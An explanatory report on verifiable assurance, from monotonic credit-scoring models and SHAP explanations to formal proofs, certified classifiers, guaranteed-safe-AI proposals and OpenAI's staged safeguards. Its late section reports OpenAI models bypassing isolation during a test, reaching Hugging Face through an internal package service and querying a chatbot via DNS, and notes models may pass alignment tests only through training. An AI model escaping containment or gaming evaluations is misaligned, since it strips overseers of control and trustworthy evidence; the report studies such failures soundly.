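McBurnett and colleagues compared NeuroDecision with an unconstrained XGBoost model for a European lender, using data on 45,000 customers. The two were almost equally accurate, with Gini coefficients of 0.421 and 0.424. SHAP showed that a high loan payment relative to income did the most to improve one customer's XGBoost score. This was useful because it exposed a relationship that a careful lender would reject, though Equifax presents it as a failure of explanation. The lender would still have to fix the model. Using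 a constrained XGBoost model might have fixed the problem with little loss of accuracy, but Equifax did not test one.

### When explanations disagree

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) supports the preference for SHAP over LIME but also raises doubts about both. It examined how explanations change when a developer groups ages into ranges. Changes in SHAP's value for age followed changes in the predicted probability fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. LIME's explanations for the same person also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from run to run as SHAP's. LIME may be measuring something different, a local slope, or random variation may be hiding a real response.

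In credit scoring, explanations also become less stable as defaults become rarer, according to research cited in *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026). This is a problem for lenders because most of their borrowers repay.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes that someone who wants to hide a model's behaviour can also deceive both methods. The methods test the model on artificial applicants, some with combinations of values that no real person has. A developer can make the model behave well on those applicants and badly on real ones.

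*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that better engineering cannot remove this gap, because the tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. An audit based on them therefore can't serve as a certificate. The argument is less convincing for Tree SHAP, which uses the trees themselves. But even an exact SHAP value is an average of several changes, some of which can have the wrong sign when the average has the right one.

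### Testing and monitoring

FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes current practice at large US banks, based on discussions with a working group of such banks. Before a bank releases a model, a separate team rebuilds it, tests it on loans from a later period, and often compares it with a simpler one. The team also checks whether the effect of each input makes sense.

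A common tool for this is the partial dependence plot, which shows the average score at each value of one input and so can hide a rare fault. In the two-tree example, 2,040 of the 100,000 past borrowers had two or more missed payments. When income rises from $55,000 to $65,000, their scores fall by 50 points and everyone else's stay the same, so the average falls by about one point. A plot with a separate line for each borrower would show the drop if it included some of those 2,040 people, but someone would still have to check the plot.

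Banks can also test the reasons on their notices. FinRegLab describes taking a refused applicant, replacing all the inputs behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant, and checking that the score improves. This test would probably expose the fault in the case of the applicant with the $65,000 income, because a higher income would not improve the score. But it covers only the applicants in the sample.

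After release, many banks track whether their applicants have changed. For each input, the population stability index adds up

(share now − share in training) × ln(share now ÷ share in training)

over all ranges of values. If the share of applicants with two or more missed payments doubled from 2% to 4%, the index would be about 0.014, far below 0.1, a common alarm level. Twice as many people would then be exposed to the fault, with no alert.

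Monitoring defaults wouldn't reveal it either. The lender refuses the affected applicants, so it never learns whether they would have repaid.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models from the start when a wrong decision can do serious harm. The paper, published in a journal in 2019, became the best-known statement of this view. Its central argument is that an explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, because one that did could be used as the model instead. The explanation is therefore sometimes wrong, and the user may not know when.

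This applies most directly to proxy models and LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one. SHAP's shares sum to the real score, but they don't show how the score would respond to a change in the inputs.

Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate than black boxes when each input column has a clear meaning. Her example was a 2018 contest in which FICO and several universities released data on applicants for home equity credit lines and asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model made of small, readable sub-scores. It was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried, so a black box was unnecessary for that dataset. However, the dataset had only 23 inputs, most of them already summaries of a credit history, which favoured a simple model.

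*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) calls it "unclear that it is ever actually necessary" to use a black box for high-stakes decisions, and notes that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising. That fits the history of ad ranking, where no one had to justify any individual prediction.

### The replies

Constrained models do lose accuracy on some data. On public leaderboards, boosted trees usually beat additive models, and the gap grows with the number of records. In credit scoring, tree ensembles beat logistic regression by a margin that *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* calls "material but not overwhelming". Nubank's gains on transaction histories came from a kind of model that no readable formula has matched so far.

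Interpretable models can also take more work. A scorecard developer has to choose inputs and bins by hand. FinRegLab points out that once the inputs are fixed, a flexible algorithm leaves the developer fewer decisions, and those are easier to document.

People may not understand a model even when its formula is simple. FinRegLab describes a developer who has four similar measures of a customer's credit limits and puts two of them in a logistic regression. Anyone can read the two weights, but the developer may not know what risk each measure captures, and the records rarely explain why the other two were left out.

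These replies are much stronger against scorecards and additive models than against monotone boosted trees. Monotonicity reduced accuracy only slightly on the public loan data, and it takes one extra setting per input. An applicant also benefits from a score that never falls as income rises, even if nobody at the bank understands the model.

Banks seem to have settled on combining constraints with post hoc tools. FinRegLab reports that most lenders do this, though the proportions vary widely. Some strictly limit complexity, while others make exceptions where it makes sense for an effect to change direction. If a plot shows an odd bump, a bank may add a monotonicity constraint to remove it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo, applies Shapley values to a network that was already monotone.

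The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Rudin's warning that explanations are an unreliable basis for trust, at least on their own, but not a general rule against complex models. With tabular loan data, a lender can usually guarantee the direction of an input's effect, keep most of the accuracy, and use SHAP to give reasons for its decisions.

### Can a weaker assurance drive out a stronger one?

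A guaranteed model can lose to a cheaper substitute even if customers would pay more for the guarantee. Suppose lenders would pay $300,000 for a model with a proven guarantee and $200,000 for one with only explanations. If they can't tell the two apart and think each equally likely, they will offer $250,000. A vendor whose guaranteed model costs $270,000 to supply will then leave the market, even though lenders would have covered that cost if they could identify the model. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of used cars.

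Bank examiners could have the same effect. For the hypothetical lender with $800 million in loans, monotonicity cost about $160,000 a year. If examiners treat SHAP charts as equal to a proof, the lender can drop the constraint and save that amount, minus the cost of the charts. Applicants won't learn of the change from their notices, which don't have to state the direction of a factor's effect.

Showing that this happened would require examples of lenders that replaced a constrained model with an unconstrained one, and records of reviewers accepting explanations in place of the guarantee the constraint had provided. If it did happen, the switch should also be more common where reviewers rely on a vendor's documents than where they can inspect the model.

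Researchers could test this mechanism by giving examiners files on two equally accurate models, one with a proof of monotonicity and the other with SHAP charts and a hidden fault like the one in the two-tree example. Suppose the examiners approved both equally often. If they rejected the faulty model once they were told about the fault, they had failed to see the difference. If they still approved it because the fault affected so few people, they had understood the guarantee and decided that it wasn't worth much.

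Public records don't yet document such a replacement at any named lender. Large banks also seem able to tell good assurance from bad, at least among explanations. Some early adopters used proxy models to produce reasons, but FinRegLab reports that the industry now widely regards those models as too inaccurate, and that the use of LIME has declined. The problem is more likely at smaller banks that buy finished models. Airbnb's engineers understood the constraint, measured the bookings lost to it, and removed it, so confusion about the guarantee can't explain their decision.

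## What does the record suggest about demand for verifiable safety in AI?

Chip makers, aircraft manufacturers and Amazon have paid for mathematical proofs when they could state a property exactly and expected a failure to cost far more than the proof. Image classifiers with proven robustness have attracted research but little visible commercial demand. Proposals to guarantee the safety of advanced AI face a harder problem, because nobody has yet stated precisely what a general-purpose system must never do. As of late 2026, OpenAI relies on containment, monitoring and written safety arguments instead of proofs.

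### Where companies have paid for proofs

| Property | Who wanted it | Cost of the assurance | Example of a costly failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A processor calculates correctly | Chip makers, after customers complained | About 20 person-years for one part of an Intel processor | Intel's 1994 division fault: $475 million |
| Flight software meets its requirements | Aviation regulators | Manufacturers rarely publish it | Boeing 737 MAX: 346 deaths and about $20 billion |
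| Outsiders cannot read a company's files | Amazon and its cloud customers | Basic checks are free to customers; Amazon's own cost is not public | Capital One's 2019 data breach: $270 million in a fine and a settlement |
| Tiny changes cannot alter an image's label | Mostly researchers | A large loss of ordinary accuracy | No comparable public case |

A proof would have prevented the division fault, but probably not the Boeing crashes or the Capital One breach.

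In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because a look-up table in the chip was missing a few entries. Intel estimated that only one in nine billion random divisions would give a wrong answer, and at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed accurate division. After a public outcry, and after IBM stopped selling computers with the chip, Intel offered everyone a replacement.

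No practical amount of testing can rule out such a fault. Two 64-bit numbers can form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. A proof is possible partly because the specification is short and requires only that the result be the exact quotient, correctly rounded. Intel's competitor AMD commissioned a machine-checked proof of division for its K5 processor in 1995. In 2009, Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that proofs had replaced much of the testing of the Core i7's execution unit. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, their work would have cost about $5 million, or 1% of Intel's loss in 1994.

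Aviation regulators demand evidence but not necessarily proofs. Manufacturers normally follow DO-178C, a standard that sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. At the highest level, developers must test every statement in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A 2011 supplement lets them replace some of these tests with proofs. Airbus was already interested in such methods. In 2003, an analysis tool called Astrée took 80 minutes to prove that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the Airbus A340 could not cause errors such as dividing by zero.

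Proving that a program does everything it should takes much more work. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code. Its developers reported in 2009 that they had spent 11 person-years on the proof and another nine on general tools. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, in a US military research programme. He also notes that the effort of proving has historically scaled poorly with the size of a system.

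Proving that software meets its requirements does not catch faults in the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software largely did what Boeing had specified, but the specification allowed a single faulty sensor to trigger repeated commands that pushed the nose down.

Amazon's cloud customers write policies that state who may read their files. A policy might let anyone read a folder of reports but refuse requests from outside the company unless the connection is encrypted. The customer may believe that this policy keeps outsiders out. Amazon's Zelkova system translates the policy into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any outside request could succeed. Here the solver would return an encrypted request from an outsider as an example. If the customer deletes the exception for encrypted connections, the solver proves that no outside request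 can succeed.

According to Amazon's Neha Rungta, the company was running about a billion of these queries a day by 2022. Customers don't need to understand logic to use them, because Amazon designed the policy language and supplies common specifications, such as "no public access". But the proof covers only the policy. In the Capital One breach, the attacker obtained the credentials of a role that was allowed to read the files, so a check for public access could have passed.

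### Certified image classifiers

Image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for people to notice. A certified classifier outputs a radius along with its label, and a proof shows that no change smaller than the radius can alter that label. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and researchers usually measure the size of a change by squaring the change in each value, adding the squares and taking the square root.

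Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to obtain such a proof by limiting how fast a network's scores can change. Write L for an upper limit on how much the network can amplify a change in its input. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a limit for the whole network, so developers usually build every layer with a limit of 1. The certified radius is then

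radius = (highest score − second-highest score) ÷ (√2 × L).

If the score is 2.0 for "cat" and 1.6 for "dog", and L is 1, the certified radius is 0.4 ÷ 1.414, or about 0.28. Ordinary networks can have a larger gap between scores and still be fragile. In one example, changing a picture by about 0.07 erased an ordinary network's gap of 10.2, while a constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same picture.

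The table shows some of the best results reported in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures in ten categories, while ImageNet has 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the model labels correctly and whose labels provably stay the same under any change within the stated radius.

| Test | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
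|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best unconstrained networks label over 90% of ImageNet pictures correctly, though they use more training data. The certified ImageNet models have two billion parameters, so being too small does not explain the gap. But accuracy improved as Hu and colleagues enlarged their models, and the gap may shrink further.

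These guarantees are also narrow. A radius of 36/255 allows someone to change one colour value by 36 of its 255 levels, or every value in a typical ImageNet picture by less than a tenth of a level. The guarantee doesn't cover fog, a new camera angle or an unfamiliar object, and it doesn't show that the label is right. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong about a picture can be certified to stay wrong after any small change.

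Software that issues certificates can also be faulty. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in one widely cited implementation. In a demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust within a radius where attacks could still change labels.

People often cite driving, medical imaging and malware detection as reasons to want certified models, but neither paper describes a product that customers buy for its certificate. A car maker has to handle bad weather and odd road layouts every day, and an attacker who wants to cause a crash has easier methods than altering pixels. The certificate therefore removes only a small part of the risk, and the remaining risk grows if certification makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

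### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. It has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions could affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a reliable upper limit on the chance that it won't.

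As a small example, an AI might control the gate of a reservoir with a 10-metre wall. The world model allows rain to raise the water by anything from 0 to 2 metres in an hour, and the gate can lower it by up to 3 metres. The specification is that the water must never rise above 10 metres. A checking program, called a gatekeeper, approves a release only if

current level − release + 2 ≤ 10.

If the water is at 9 metres, the gatekeeper rejects a release of half a metre, because the level could reach 10.5 metres, and accepts a release of 1 metre. Even at 10 metres, a release of 2 metres is safe. Because the gatekeeper can always permit some release, a short proof shows that the reservoir never overflows in the world model. The proof depends only on the gatekeeper, so nobody has to understand the AI that proposes the releases.

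Even with a correct proof, the reservoir could overflow if a storm added 3 metres in an hour or debris jammed the gate. The AI could also flood a village downstream by releasing too much water, because the specification doesn't cover the village.

### Can anyone specify or model real-world harm?

Andrew Dickson argued in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to models of the world, not the world, and that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model well enough. For example, proving that a newly designed protein could not harm anyone would require a model of its effects on the human body. Developers would also need a precise way to tell manipulation from good advice before they could prove that an AI never manipulates people.

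Dalrymple and colleagues write that the detail a world model needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system, and that the model should err on the side of caution where possible. For the reservoir, the model can allow for the heaviest plausible rain instead of predicting the weather.

However, a more cautious model leaves fewer actions that count as safe. If the model allowed for 5 metres of rain in an hour, no release could keep a full reservoir safe, so the operator would have to keep the water much lower at all times. Under a cautious model, almost any answer from a general assistant that advises millions of people could count as potentially harmful. The proposal therefore seems much more promising for an AI that controls one machine than for one that can do most office work.

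Writing a specification also means deciding questions on which people disagree, such as how much risk is acceptable and who may impose it on others. Cheaper computation won't resolve these disagreements. Ammann lists them among the programme's open problems and wants the people affected to help set specifications.

Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Models may do well on alignment tests, which measure whether they behave as their developers intend, only because training taught them to pass. Cotra adds that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Someone would have to state those claims exactly before a verifier could help.

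### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that is the largest test of these ideas among the projects discussed here. It began under David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 proposal. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

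In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because frontier models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs.

It later cancelled a second round of funding for physical systems such as power grids. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection to the public if anyone can use an equally powerful system without one. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also judged in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

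The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for building software with proofs of its key security properties. According to ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the work runs in eight-week sprints so that teams can raise their ambitions as AI improves.

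ARIA's programme set out to make powerful AI act under guarantees, and now mostly uses AI to prove that other software is secure. ARIA made this change before most potential customers had anything to buy, so it doesn't show that they rejected guaranteed AI. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is developing tools with industrial partners, so there may be some commercial interest. But most of the funding still comes from the British government, which gives little evidence of what AI companies would pay.

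### What leading laboratories use instead

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents the practice as one way for developers to show why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy.

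In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

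OpenAI followed this on November 18 with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for each stage from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed summary in Japanese, describes them as follows.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Computers cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
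| Use by employees | The internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment training, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Many users and outside systems | Alignment training, filters and later investigation of misuse |

A safety review comes before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. It can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

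Isolating AI models has already failed more than once. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used an internal service for software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet. On September 20, another model sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after 2.5 hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

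These incidents show how an argument from several safeguards differs from a proof. If three safeguards each fail in 1% of attempts and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one attempt in a million. If one shared weakness disables all three in 0.1% of attempts, they fail together in at least one attempt in a thousand. The reader of a safety case has to judge whether the safeguards are independent. In a proof, independence is either explicitly assumed or proved, and the conclusion then covers every case in the model. A safety case can contain a proof, for example that one network cannot reach another, but the larger claim that the AI is safe still depends on judgement.

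That judgement is easier to trust if outsiders can examine the evidence. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

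### Why demand for AI safety may be different

Airbnb's decision to give up its price guarantee after losing bookings is weak evidence of what a company would sacrifice to prevent a disaster. Monotonicity is a narrow property, and if a travel site ranks a home too low because of its price, a guest may book another one. Intel and the aircraft manufacturers faced much larger losses, and they accepted the cost of strong assurance.

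AI companies have already accepted some delays for the sake of safety. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training after a series of incidents. Neither company bought a proof of safety, but a market for such proofs could only start if companies were willing to give something up for safety.

The difference in stakes may still not create enough private demand, because a company doesn't bear all the harm it could cause. In an invented example, a guarantee lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth about $10 billion a year to society. The owners of a company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so the same guarantee is worth up to $500 million a year to them. If it reduced profits by $2 billion a year, it would still benefit society, but the owners would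 have a financial reason to refuse it. Even if managers care about more than money, they may be competing with others who don't.

### Why the comparison may hold

AI developers compete on what their models can do, much as platforms compete on clicks and bookings. A developer that accepts a limit can lose customers to one that doesn't, and customers can see a missing capability much more easily than a disaster that didn't happen. Cotra argues that lasting safety will probably require industry-wide technical standards. Such standards would remove much of the competitive penalty for accepting limits, but they require the kind of agreement that ARIA no longer expects to come in time for gatekeepers.

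Specifications also pose the same problem here, and probably a worse one. Developers can constrain how a model uses a ticket's price or a borrower's income, but a language model has no input labelled "danger" for them to constrain. Whether a use is harmful depends on meaning and context, so a rule that forbids certain words would block a doctor's legitimate question while missing a criminal's request that avoids those words.

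Certified image classifiers are the closest precedent, because they apply a safety guarantee to large neural networks with raw inputs. The intended rule, that an invisible change to a picture shouldn't change its label, is nearly always correct. The methods for enforcing it still limit what a network can do, because they exclude many networks that would obey the rule, just as a ban on negative weights excludes many monotone functions. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with certificates comparable to those of the best image networks. Enforcing even a precise and sensible safety rule could therefore greatly reduce a model's abilities.

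Developers can also offer weaker substitutes for proof. If customers and officials accept a well-written safety case as readily as a proof, a developer has little reason to pay for the proof, just as a lender could replace a constraint with charts that explain its scores. This would matter most for properties that can be proved, because elsewhere there is no proof for a safety case to replace.

### Cheaper proofs, but not cheaper specifications

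AI can now write proofs that a computer checks step by step. The checker can be a small program, so people don't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Dalrymple told ARIA that this also makes cheating harder, because the AI has to prove the result for every case, not just for a list of tests.

AI could save much of the labor of proving software correct. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At the rate of the seL4 project, proving a program of that length correct by hand would take about 20 person-years. If AI reduced this to days, companies could afford proofs for software they now only test.

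Even if AI made proofs cheaper, the cost of deciding what to prove would remain. For example, a project might spend £300,000 on a specification and £2 million on the proof. If AI made the proof a hundred times cheaper, the total would fall from £2.3 million to £320,000, and the specification's share would rise from 13% to 94%. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

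A careless specification can make a valid proof worthless. A developer might ask an AI for a program that sorts a list of names and require only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the AI can prove it. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. It is easy to notice that this requirement is missing, but a similar omission in a 50-page specification of a bank's payment system might be harder to spot.

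Proofs that are easier to produce could soon help contain AI systems, even if nobody can prove that the systems themselves are safe. "No program on these machines can send data to the internet" is much easier to state than "this model will not cause harm", and it resembles the access rules that Amazon already checks. But OpenAI's September incident shows how easily a simpler version of that claim could leave a gap. A proof that the machines could not open an ordinary internet connection would not have ruled out questions sent through DNS, unless the network model used in the proof included that route.

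### Demand from courts and laws

Courts could change what developers are willing to pay for. In some negligence cases, American judges compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test associated with Judge Learned Hand. If a containment failure has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is $10 million. A company could defend not buying a $20 million safety proof, but that defence would be much weaker if AI lowered the price to $1 million. The plaintiff would still have to show that the proof would have prevented the damage, which would be hard if the harm came from something outside the specification.

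Two new laws, California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, already require some assurance of safety, but neither requires a mathematical proof. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces the severe risks these laws cover. OpenAI also supports mandatory national safety requirements and California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Its support may be sincere, but a company that helps write the rules can also steer them towards evidence it already produces.

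Proofs could plausibly enter such a system as they did in aviation, where regulators required strong evidence and manufacturers adopted proofs for properties that would otherwise need expensive tests. An AI auditor could ask for evidence that training computers have no route to the internet, and a developer might find a proof the cheapest way to provide it. If the auditor asked whether a model would ever manipulate its users, the developer would have no exact specification to prove and would have to rely on tests, monitoring and argument.
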